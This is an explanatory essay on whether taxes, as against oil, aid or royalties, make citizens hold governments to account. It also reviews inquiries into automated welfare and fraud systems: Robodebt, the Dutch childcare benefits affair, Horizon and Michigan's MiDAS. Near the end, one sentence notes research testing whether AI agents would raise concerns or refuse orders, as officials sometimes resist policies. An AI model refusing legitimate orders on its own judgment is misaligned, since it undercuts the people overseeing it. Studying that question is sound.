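*Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* (Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón, 2025) found that the same reform also affected local taxes. Municipalities that gained royalties collected less tax, leaving their total income about the same. Those that lost royalties collected more tax, but not enough to make up the loss. If both studies are right, residents' lives may have improved while their councils came to depend on them less.

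Other studies of Colombia suggest that municipalities don't always give up taxes when they receive royalties. *The effectiveness of natural resources funds* (Ome, Giles Álvarez and colleagues, 2026) found that royalties had no effect on local tax revenue. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* (2023) followed 1,078 municipalities from 2006 to 2017 and found that, among those producing royalties, the ones with more efficient administrations made a greater effort to collect taxes. A council with a working tax office may keep collecting taxes even when it could manage without the money.

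### How far towns resemble states

Elections continued in all three countries, and mayors still faced federal auditors in Brazil and disciplinary prosecution in Colombia. A national government with oil money has no higher government to audit it, so a windfall could do more damage at the national level. But a national windfall gets far more news coverage than a small town's grant, so the damage could be smaller if windfalls cause harm mainly because voters don't know about them.

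Most of the changes in revenue were small too. Ten reais was about 2% of annual revenue per person in the municipalities that joined the tax programme. Town councils also don't need to pay for an army to stay in power, so these studies can't test the bargaining theory's threshold, where a ruler has enough rent to survive a tax strike. Brazil's grants came partly from federal income tax, so some residents had paid for them indirectly.

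Norway's richest hydropower municipalities, which get half or more of their revenue from a windfall, are the main exception on size. Their residents don't appear to have lost interest in local politics. Jørgen Juel Andersen, Jon Fiva and Gisle Natvik found in 2014 that higher hydropower income increased turnout in Norwegian local elections, perhaps because the winners had more money to spend. But national law requires these municipalities to provide schools and elderly care, however little they need their residents' taxes.

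## Experiments on whether taxed citizens demand more

Towns in Brazil and Colombia got more out of local taxes than out of the same amount in grants or royalties. One explanation is that people watch public money more closely when it comes from their own taxes. Researchers can't test this directly with town records, because a council may build classrooms that nobody demanded. Experimenters have tested whether taxed people become more willing to check the accounts, sign a petition or punish a leader, but few have looked at how those in power respond.

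### Paying to punish a leader

*Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin, 2016) describes a game that 371 residents of Kampala, Uganda, played for real money in 2012. Each round paired a "Citizen" with a "Leader". In the tax version, the Citizen received 1,000 shillings (about 40 US cents) and paid half of it in tax, which the researchers doubled to make a fund of 1,000. In the grant version, the Citizen received 500 shillings and paid no tax, and the researchers supplied the whole fund. Either way, the Citizen had 500 shillings when the Leader decided how to split the fund between the two of them. The Citizen could then pay 100 shillings to make the Leader lose 400. Punishing the Leader earned the Citizen nothing, and it couldn't secure better treatment in later rounds because each round brought a new partner.

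The minimum Citizens would accept without punishing the Leader averaged 408 shillings in the grant version and 460 in the tax version, about 13% more. Taxation had almost no effect on teenagers, but it raised the minimum by 30%, from 362 shillings to 470, among men aged 20 or over who had recently earned wages. These men had the most experience of paying tax. The estimate for them is less certain because they were a much smaller group than the full 296 Citizens.

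Martin's explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In her model, citizens judge their position against their income before tax, and they punish a government when the harm they feel from its misspending outweighs the effort of acting. Suppose that losses feel twice as strong as gains, and that a government with a budget of 4 per person provides services worth only 1. If citizens paid the 4 in tax, the missing 3 is a loss to them and feels like 2 × 3 = 6. If the money came from oil, the missing 3 is a gain they missed and feels like 3. If protesting takes effort that feels like 4, only the taxed citizens protest.

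The extra anger over misused taxes seems to come from losing one's own money, rather than from a stricter standard of fairness for leaders who spend tax money. Martin ran a version with 649 new players in which an untaxed Observer decided whether to punish the Leader, and Observers were no stricter about taxes than about grants. If the anger does depend on losing one's own money, then when a government taxes only a few people, everyone else can't be counted on to watch how the money is spent.

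Martin's players paid tax out of money they had been given, whereas most taxpayers have worked for theirs. In *Accountability and taxation*, Sjursen (2023) tested whether this matters in an online game with Americans, using the decisions of 739 people who played citizens. Each leader controlled $2 and chose how much to put into a pool that benefited both players. In some groups the players earned the $2 by working, and in others it was a windfall. Sjursen also varied whether the players held the money before paying it as tax or it went straight to the leader.

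| Change in willingness to punish, in standard deviations | Money went straight to the leader | Players held it, then paid it as tax |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall | Baseline | +0.13 (not statistically significant) |
| Earned by the players' work | +0.04 (not statistically significant) | +0.19 (borderline) |

On average, the largest contribution that citizens still punished was 30% of the $2 in the baseline group and 37% when they had earned the money and paid it as tax. If taxation had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Sjursen concludes that people must both earn the money and hold it for taxation to have an effect. The evidence for that is thin because the estimates of 0.13 and 0.19 are close and imprecise. The group that received a windfall and then paid tax on it is especially relevant because it resembles a dividend that a government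 pays out and partly taxes back, an idea also raised for AI revenue.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) built an experiment into a public awareness campaign with 1,863 people in Indonesia. Some thought about public money as a windfall, while others went through a simulated tax payment. Paler also gave some people information about how the government was spending the money. She measured their reactions with a survey and a postcard campaign. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and to act against the politicians in office. But among people who had the spending information, the windfall group cared as much about misuse as the tax group did.

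The second result suggests that published accounts or a good local newspaper could partly substitute for taxation, if people neglect a windfall mainly because nobody tells them where it went. Gadenne's comparison of Brazilian towns with and without a radio station also supports this idea. The first result is narrower than it sounds, because Sjursen notes that the simulated tax raised people's stated willingness to monitor the government but didn't significantly change how much they took part in politics.

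An experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, used a real tax. The provincial government sent collectors to neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356, where they registered properties and collected a tax that most residents had never paid before. The economist Jonathan Weigel reported in 2020 that about 12% of owners paid in the neighbourhoods collectors visited, and almost none elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or hand in an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. This is the best evidence that taxation makes people more active in real politics, because residents had to spend time and money to take part.

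But loss aversion may not be the reason. Most residents paid nothing, so for losses to explain the whole increase, about four in ten of those who paid would have had to start taking part because they had paid. According to Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, Weigel attributes the increase to the collectors' visits, which showed residents that the state was more capable than they had thought. Meetings are more worth attending when the officials there can get things done. If he is right, a government might increase participation as much by visibly spending oil money well, without taxing anyone.

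### Tax, oil and aid in Ghana and Uganda

The largest experiments found no difference between sources of money. In *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues interviewed 3,653 Ghanaians and 3,186 Ugandans in samples designed to be nationally representative. Interviewers told everyone that a large sum, at least 2.1 billion cedis in Ghana or 5 trillion shillings in Uganda, was coming to improve people's lives. They randomly assigned people to hear that the money would come from newly discovered oil, foreign aid, or taxes on wages and purchases that everyone would pay. A fourth group heard that foreign governments would give the money to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) instead of the state.

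The interviewers then gave people the option of signing a petition for an independent agency to track the money, texting their member of parliament, or donating some of their interview payment to groups that monitor the government.

| | Ghana | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition in their own name | 53% | 51% |
| Gave money to a monitoring group | 48% | 58% |
| Average gift, as a share of the payment | 35% | 39% |

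People acted over oil and aid money about as often as over taxes, and they thought officials were about equally likely to misuse all three. The estimates were precise enough to make a large difference unlikely. The researchers found no meaningful differences when they looked separately at opposition supporters, people who distrusted the government, and better-off people in towns, who are more likely to notice the taxes they pay. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability* also reports no difference between aid and oil in six experiments in the two countries.

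Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. About 30% of people couldn't say later where the money was coming from, and more forgot when the source was taxation, but the result was the same among those who remembered. Ugandans also became more willing to act when the aid was going to NGOs, so they had evidently taken in who would receive it. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest that people regard money that reaches the government as hard to trace and easy to steal, whatever its source.

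These findings don't directly contradict Martin's. Her players watched someone take half their coins, whereas people in the survey heard a sentence about taxes they would pay in future. The survey shows that simply calling money tax revenue doesn't make people more watchful, but it didn't test what happens when someone actually collects a tax from them.

### Politicians and officials

If voters watch tax money more closely, politicians should have noticed. De la Cuesta and colleagues gave the same four descriptions to about 500 current and former members of parliament, 300 in Ghana and 200 in Uganda, and asked how much the money would benefit the public and how much influence the members would have over it. Members expected no more public benefit from taxes than from oil or aid, and no more influence over how the government spent tax money. Ghanaian members did expect to have less influence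 over aid that went to NGOs. These politicians don't seem to have felt special pressure from taxpayers, but they were not a random sample, and the survey recorded what they believed, not how they voted on budgets.

Officials matter too, because many can choose to help or ignore the people who come to them. Sigman, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bureaucrats Contribute to the Resource Curse?*, surveyed more than 3,000 central government employees in Accra and Kampala. They told roughly half of them, chosen at random, about an increase in oil revenue, then asked everyone how important it was to respond to taxpayers, whether the government should favour districts that supported it, and whether officials could use state resources for themselves.

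The news made no difference in Uganda. In Ghana it made officials somewhat less interested in responding to taxpayers but no more tolerant of favouritism or private gain. The biggest change was among badly paid officials without political connections. Sigman and colleagues call them "disgruntled employees", who expected to see none of the oil money and lost interest in serving the public. The researchers had expected the biggest change among supporters of the ruling party, who stood to gain from the oil.

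The explanation came after the results, so it needs a new test. It describes a kind of drift that rentier state theory leaves out, in which a windfall makes officials less helpful by making them feel left out, without any request from the ruler. But oil supplied only about 7% of Ghana's domestic revenue in the years before the survey, and Uganda hadn't started production. Officials in a state that has depended on oil revenue for decades might answer differently.

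### A feeling that the money is yours

The published version of the Ghana and Uganda survey, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), offers two reasons for its result. Many people may feel that public money belongs to them wherever it comes from, and many may not notice the taxes they pay because value-added tax (VAT) is hidden in prices.

de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Owning It*, develop the first idea. They define psychological ownership of a budget as the sense that the money is one's own, whatever the law says, and argue that it has to come before loss aversion, since people can't feel the loss of something they never thought was theirs. Paying tax would be one way to acquire that sense. If there are others, a government that lives on oil could face demands as strong as one that lives on taxes.

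The researchers tested this in Kampala with a game much like Martin's, using 1,032 people as Citizens. Paying tax raised the minimum Citizens would accept from a 1,000-shilling fund by about 42 shillings. In another version, the fund came from oil and nobody paid tax, but the researchers told Citizens that half of it was "the share of the oil money that belongs to you". That raised the minimum by about 44 shillings, even though Citizens never held the money. The same message about foreign aid raised it by about 40 shillings. When the researchers said only that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans, the minimum did not rise.

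The effect mostly disappeared outside the game. In a national survey of 2,514 Ugandans, interviewers told some people how much oil or aid money the government had received over ten years and what an equal share would have been for their village and household. These people then planned how to spend their household's share. Among heads of household, the group the researchers focused on, the exercise raised feelings of ownership by about a third of a standard deviation. But an index of four actions, such as messaging a national official or paying for a text message to learn about public spending, rose by only 0.04 standard deviations for aid and 0.02 for oil, and neither increase was statistically significant.

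*Owning It* reports a larger increase, of about 0.2 standard deviations, among people who doubted that they could influence politics. But the researchers had predicted that more confident people would respond most, and those people if anything did slightly less than before. The paper also argues from a statistical analysis that ownership encouraged action while something else in the exercise, perhaps dismay at the sums involved, discouraged it. That could be right, but the analysis assumes that no other trait makes people both feel more ownership and act more. Wealthier and better-educated people felt more ownership, and other differences may have gone unmeasured.

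Peru was a favourable place to try again because its law sends part of the tax on mining companies back to the regions where they dig, and officials present this money, the *canon*, as compensation to local people. Alvarado and colleagues surveyed 1,950 people in four mining districts in 2024. They chose districts where local taxes and mining brought in similar amounts, so that interviewers could quote the same budget and truthfully attribute it to either source. Interviewers also told some people that the mining money was meant to compensate "local people like you", or that the tax money came from villagers like them.

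The message about compensation was meant to create a sense of ownership without tax, but it didn't significantly increase people's sense that the mining money was theirs. The message about taxes slightly increased their sense of owning tax money, by about 0.15 points on a four-point scale. Neither message made people more likely to sign a request for the mayor to explain the budget, or to give up a tenth of their payment to send the mayor a postcard.

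Alvarado and colleagues did find more interest in monitoring among people who received the tax message and said they felt ownership. They chose this comparison after finding no overall effect. People who felt ownership were more interested in monitoring even when they had received no message, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the message worked.

The Peruvian message was only a sentence or two long, much like the statement that Uganda's oil belongs to all Ugandans, which also failed. The longer exercise in Uganda made people feel ownership but led to little action. The two studies give a government or charity little reason to expect that telling people they own a windfall will make them defend it. Leaders can also discourage a sense of public ownership, as Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has done by calling the country's oil "my oil".

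In Peru, 65 people who had received one of the ownership messages sent a postcard. Those who had heard about taxes asked for more private or narrowly local benefits than those who had heard about mining, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With so few cards the difference may not hold up, but it suggests that a taxpayer who demands more may want a favour rather than a better school for everyone.

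### Taxes hidden in prices

Most people in poor countries pay tax mainly when they buy things. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, by de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, cites a survey in which only 25% of Ugandans said they paid income tax in 2011–12, although almost everyone pays VAT or sales tax. People notice a new VAT, and several African governments have faced protests when they introduced one. But once shoppers are used to the higher prices, they may think of them simply as what things cost.

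The researchers simulated a direct tax and a purchase tax in games in Uganda. When players could see the purchase tax as clearly as the direct tax, both made them more willing to punish a leader. When the researchers made the purchase tax harder to see, its effect fell by half. The less visible tax also gave players less of a sense of loss and of ownership, the feelings that are supposed to make taxpayers watchful.

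The results in Peru fit this account. In the group that received no information, 42% said they had paid no tax in the past year, even after interviewers read out a list that included sales tax. The tax message increased feelings of ownership only among people who knew they had paid at least two kinds of tax.

Hidden taxes can't fully explain why the big survey in Ghana and Uganda found no difference, because participants were told outright that everyone would be paying. But hidden taxes change what we should expect from a government that relies on its citizens for revenue. If it collects taxes through prices, citizens could in principle withhold money by buying less or trading off the books, yet few of them may notice that they are paying. A state can therefore depend heavily on money that citizens could withhold, which is what the bargaining theory concerns, while few of them feel the loss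 that the psychological account requires.

### From a demand to a response

Even where taxation raised people's demands, it raised them only modestly. In Martin's game, the smallest share of the fund that the average Citizen would accept rose from about 41% to 46%. The average Citizen would therefore reject 30% and accept 60%, whether taxed or not. Punishing the Leader also cost little, always worked and carried no risk. Outside the game, a protester may need thousands of others to join in and may face the police.

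Martin roughly estimates what the effect might mean in practice, while warning that such extrapolation is "fraught with peril". One study found only 43% of Ugandan teachers in their classrooms. If local taxes paid their salaries and attendance rose by 13%, as demands did in the game, the figure would reach about 49%, which is 15 more days in class a year for each teacher. The calculation assumes that teachers or their employers would fully meet parents' extra demands.

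Leaders in the games gave no more when the money came from taxes. Martin found no significant difference between what Leaders shared in the tax and grant versions, though she had few Leaders to study. Sjursen studied 957, and their contributions were about the same whether citizens had earned the money and paid it as tax or it was a windfall. Most of them were already contributing everything, so they had little room to give more. They also played only once, with a stranger, and couldn't learn from being punished, whereas a mayor can learn from a predecessor's election loss.

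Petitions are closer to real politics, but signing one is easy when an interviewer is holding the form. In Peru, 67% of people who had received no message signed the request for a meeting, while only 11% would pay to send the postcard. We therefore can't infer much from the high rates of signing in Ghana and Uganda about how many people would go to a meeting on their own. The ease of signing doesn't bias a comparison between tax and oil, because interviewers asked everyone in the same way.

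Most of the experiments also measured people's reactions within minutes or hours, whereas drift takes years. One result hints that the effect of paying tax can outlast the payment. Martin's players played both versions of the game, and those who paid tax first were almost as demanding afterwards in the grant version, with a gap of only 2 shillings. If habits formed by taxation last for years, citizens might keep watching a government for some time after it stops taxing them, but a single session in Kampala isn't enough to show this.

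The experiments didn't measure whether services improved. The studies of Brazilian and Colombian towns fill part of that gap, but they didn't measure whether citizens demanded more. Nobody has yet followed the whole sequence in one place, from a new tax to citizens complaining more to the government changing what it does.

Martin's examples from Uganda suggest what the chain might look like. In 2012, nearly $20 million of foreign aid vanished from accounts in the prime minister's office. Donors cut about $300 million in payments, but she found no reports of protests. That same year, the town of Lira stopped collecting rubbish from its market, where traders pay fees to the local government. The traders dumped buckets of rubbish in front of city hall, and collection quickly resumed. They had also lost customers because of the rubbish, so the fees may not have been their main grievance.

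A government can also respond to taxpayers' demands by dropping the tax. Uganda used to levy a "graduated tax" on all adult men and could jail those who didn't pay. The opposition made the tax a rallying point, and the government abolished it in 2006. Many local observers told researchers that people then became less engaged with the government, even though the two sides had never struck a bargain over the tax. Abolishing a tax is easier for a government that has oil or some other income of its own to replace the lost revenue.

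## Public inquiries into automated government decisions

People who live on benefits have little to bargain with when a government office decides their case, because they pay little direct tax and can't go elsewhere. They may still get a fair hearing if the official handling it has discretion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Lipsky (1980) argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public in effect make policy, because the rules leave them so many choices.

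Discretion can help or harm the people an office serves. Veterans' hospitals in the United States could once treat outpatients only if they were about to be admitted, so doctors got round the rule by listing patients for admissions they didn't expect to happen. When the hospitals began to allow ordinary outpatient care, one hospital's list shrank from 122 patients to 73 in five months. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule meant to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff who preferred their traditional tenants, elderly white people, told them how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing.

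Lipsky expected officials' discretion to survive because people's circumstances vary too much for a rulebook, and because the public wants compassion from officials as well as impartiality. He wrote that this work needs judgment "that cannot be programmed". He also thought that officials who meet claimants every day keep some sense of what those people need, however much the job hardens them. Governments have since programmed many of these judgments. Public inquiries cover only the failures, so they can't show how often automation goes wrong, but they describe in unusual detail how the failures happened.

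### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

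Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. If her benefit was A$600 a fortnight, and people earning A$1,000 weren't entitled to any, she now appears to owe A$7,800. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$8,580, although she owes nothing. (The benefit figures are invented, but the penalty is real.)

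The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that help reached them when they needed it. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry, explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that income averaging contradicted policies governments had followed since the 1980s.

The inquiry, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the scheme reversed the burden of proof. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and contacted claimants, and employers if necessary, before deciding that anyone owed money. Under Robodebt, claimants had to prove that they didn't owe money. They might need payslips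 from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

Many people never replied, often because the letter had gone to an old address or an online account they no longer used. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to charge debts to 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Claimants gained no leverage by refusing to pay, because the department could deduct the money from their benefits or take their tax refunds.

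The government planned to check 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years and expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also heard evidence that some people had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

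An initial settlement paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, but SBS reported that it didn't take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. That averages A$3,800 each. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

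### Warnings that changed nothing

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. A note to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the version going to Cabinet said no legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging.

Members of a tribunal that heard benefit appeals later ruled in several cases that averaging a person's income couldn't prove a debt. The Department of Human Services neither appealed nor changed the system. It recalculated the debt of each person who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so other claimants couldn't use them. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging wasn't permissible, and the Department of Social Services left it as a draft.

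Some front-line staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 about debts she could see were wrong. She still had the sense of claimants' needs that Lipsky described, but because of the software, she could no longer act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency genuinely consult front-line staff about new programmes and respond to what they report.

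The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into the scheme in early 2017. Officials gave his office a misleading account of the 2014 advice, and he reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers then cited his report to defend the scheme, and a check meant to protect claimants helped keep it going for two more years.

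### Whether Robodebt had villains

Australia's Robodebt scheme is hard to classify as drift if drift requires that no one acted in bad faith. The Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services by telling them that the scheme wouldn't use averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. He had taken 51 proposals to Cabinet for that year's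 budget and had relied on his department's assurance that the scheme needed no legislation. The commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made couldn't be used in a criminal court.

The same report attributes Withnell's conduct partly to ordinary office failings. His branch knew very little social security law and didn't properly involve the department's lawyers. The timetable was unrealistic, and a senior manager was pressing staff to deliver. The report also quotes Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first settlement, as saying that between a conspiracy and a stuff-up, "one should usually choose a stuff up".

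Robodebt therefore only partly passes the no-villain test. Neither official seems to have wanted to charge people false debts, and much of the harm came from people chasing savings without asking who would pay for them. But the two deceptions came when the truth might have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented Cabinet from approving the scheme without new legislation.

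The government may have been responding to most voters while ignoring the people it was supposed to support. Ministers said they were protecting taxpayers, and being tough on benefit fraud was popular, although the Royal Commission heard that such fraud was minuscule.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years the tax office applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share had to return the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €8,000, and a mother can prove she paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, the tax office would count €9,500 of costs, cut her allowance to €7,600, and ask her to repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €8,000.

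From 2013, the tax office also used a risk-scoring model. It learned from past cases which applications were likely to contain errors, and sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. Its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for questioning the score.

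Much of the harm didn't involve the model. In one case, investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the allowances of about 300 parents who used it, without first examining each family's situation. Parliament had passed the law and, after an earlier fraud scandal, demanded a crackdown. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law had allowed proportionate repayments after all.

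In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote a memo saying that the office had treated the parents in the childminding case reprehensibly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, the tax office, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election in March 2021.

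This case is a better example than Robodebt of drift without a villain. Some officials behaved badly, and managers ignored Palmen's memo, but judges applied the all-or-nothing rule in open court, so it didn't depend on secrecy. Many people in different institutions did what they thought the law or the public required, and none of them took responsibility for the result.

Palmen, now the minister responsible for redress, reported in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025 and that the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each victim gets at least €30,000, and the average award in the first stage was about €40,400. Officials had settled 11,200 of the 19,903 objections filed against decisions under the redress scheme.

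The number of victims is in dispute. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they weren't entitled to. In some cases the tax office had stopped a parent's allowance, saying the parent hadn't answered its letters, and then couldn't show that it had sent any. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) rejects NRC's account, arguing that mailing records can't show what happened in a parent's case. The minister also refused to reopen the assessments, which would have been the only way to find out what happened.

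Many parents had losses that the first payment doesn't cover, such as a home or a business. By June 2026 over 20,000 had claimed for further losses, and the ministry expects about 26,000 to do so eventually. The ministry moved parents away from the committee that had been assessing these claims because the committee would have taken another ten to twenty years to clear the queue. Courts can fine the government for each day it misses a deadline, but the Council of State concluded in June 2026 that the fines no longer worked as an incentive. Parents who want full compensation for unusually large losses still have to show that the affair caused those losses, so part of the burden of proof has returned to the people the tax office wronged.

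The government aims to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026 one foundation that handles claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). That month EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that a promised review of cases in which children had been taken into care wasn't going ahead for now. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. The ruling could affect many other families, and Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

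### Horizon and Michigan

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, whose contracts made them responsible for losses. When faults in Horizon produced false shortfalls, the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay the money and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, which subpostmasters could rarely do because they couldn't inspect the system. About 1,000 people were convicted across the United Kingdom.

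A public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, covering the harm people suffered and their compensation. It found that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon's data were always accurate.

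Horizon is the weakest example here of drift without a villain. Nobody planned the faults, and an investigator who trusted the software might have acted in good faith. But someone had to decide to accuse each person prosecuted, and the Post Office kept bringing cases after staff had learned of faults. That conduct is much closer to a cover-up than to drift, even if it began with misplaced trust in a computer.

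From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The system could spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did over a year, and treat any mismatch with the earnings the worker had reported as possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. Someone who didn't answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000 plus interest.

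The agency later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of about 22,000 fully automated cases had put the error rate at 93%. Michigan's failures can be explained fairly easily without assuming that anyone meant harm, since the system was badly designed, the penalty was harsh and too few people checked the results.

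### Harm from the software and harm from the policy

The Michigan figures are the best evidence of how much of the damage came from removing people. Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate, although officials may have handled different kinds of cases. Even with officials involved, more than four in ten accusations were wrong, so putting an official back into the process would still have left a great deal of harm. The fourfold penalty set by state law made each mistake far more expensive.

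In the Netherlands, most of the damage came from the policy of making parents repay their whole allowance over a small error. A model that ignored citizenship would have changed which parents the tax office checked, but not how much they had to repay for such an error. The ministry's five criteria for deciding whether officials treated a parent with bias support this, because they include things an official can do without a computer, such as stopping an allowance without individual assessment, demanding too many documents and punishing the slightest irregularity.

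Robodebt automated a rule that was unlawful whoever applied it. In 2015, before the online system was ready, staff ran a manual version that also charged debts based on employers' figures when people didn't respond. Staff had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year, but in late 2016 the automated system began sending 20,000 notices a week. A compliance officer who applied averaging by hand could also have noticed that a student's earnings stopped when term began.

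Horizon differs from the other cases because the software itself showed losses that had not occurred. It took the Post Office's contracts, its prosecutors and the courts' presumption that computers work correctly to turn those errors into convictions and prison sentences.

Automation also limited what a complaint could achieve. When a claimant persuades an official that a rule gives absurd results, the official may apply it differently to the next person. Robodebt's software kept repeating the error, and the department could settle with people who complained and keep charging everyone else. Someone has to be able to examine and change the whole system to correct such an error. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could check them, and having a public body audit how the decisions affect people.

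### How people stopped them

In all four cases, people outside the institution had to force a change, usually after years of trying. By January 2017, Australian newspapers were running many stories about false debts, but the government attacked its critics and continued. Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato then challenged their debts in the Federal Court with help from legal aid lawyers. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. Because of the two cases, it also sought advice from the government's own Solicitor-General, who said in September 2019 that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government stopped the practice that November and conceded Amato's case.

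In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez persisted on behalf of the parents, and the national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL kept publishing documents, while the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions. In Britain, 555 claimants led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates won in the High Court in 2019. Parliament cancelled hundreds of convictions in 2024, after a television drama made the scandal widely known. Michigan stopped letting software decide fraud cases in 2015, when workers and a trade union sued. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to people it had wrongly accused.

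Explicit control therefore eventually worked, even for people with almost nothing to withhold. It depended heavily on courts whose rulings bound the whole institution, and on documents and witnesses that lawyers could obtain. Elections helped less because claimants are a small share of voters, although Australia's Royal Commission came about only because a new government took office in 2022.

### Audits of newer AI

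None of the four systems resembled today's AI. Robodebt did arithmetic and couldn't have interpreted a letter explaining that someone had worked only during the school holidays. A modern language model can, which weakens Lipsky's claim that machines can't replace this kind of judgment. Claimants might even get a more patient hearing from it than from an overworked clerk. Lipsky's other point was that officials may resist a policy they think is wrong. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents would also raise concerns or refuse orders.

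Audits suggest governments are adopting AI faster than they are learning to supervise it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that uses of generative AI at eleven federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Many of these were for internal work such as drafting and summarising, so the total doesn't show how often the systems influence decisions about people. In Britain, a parliamentary committee complained in March 2025 that government bodies had published only 33 records under a standard meant to tell the public which algorithms they use.

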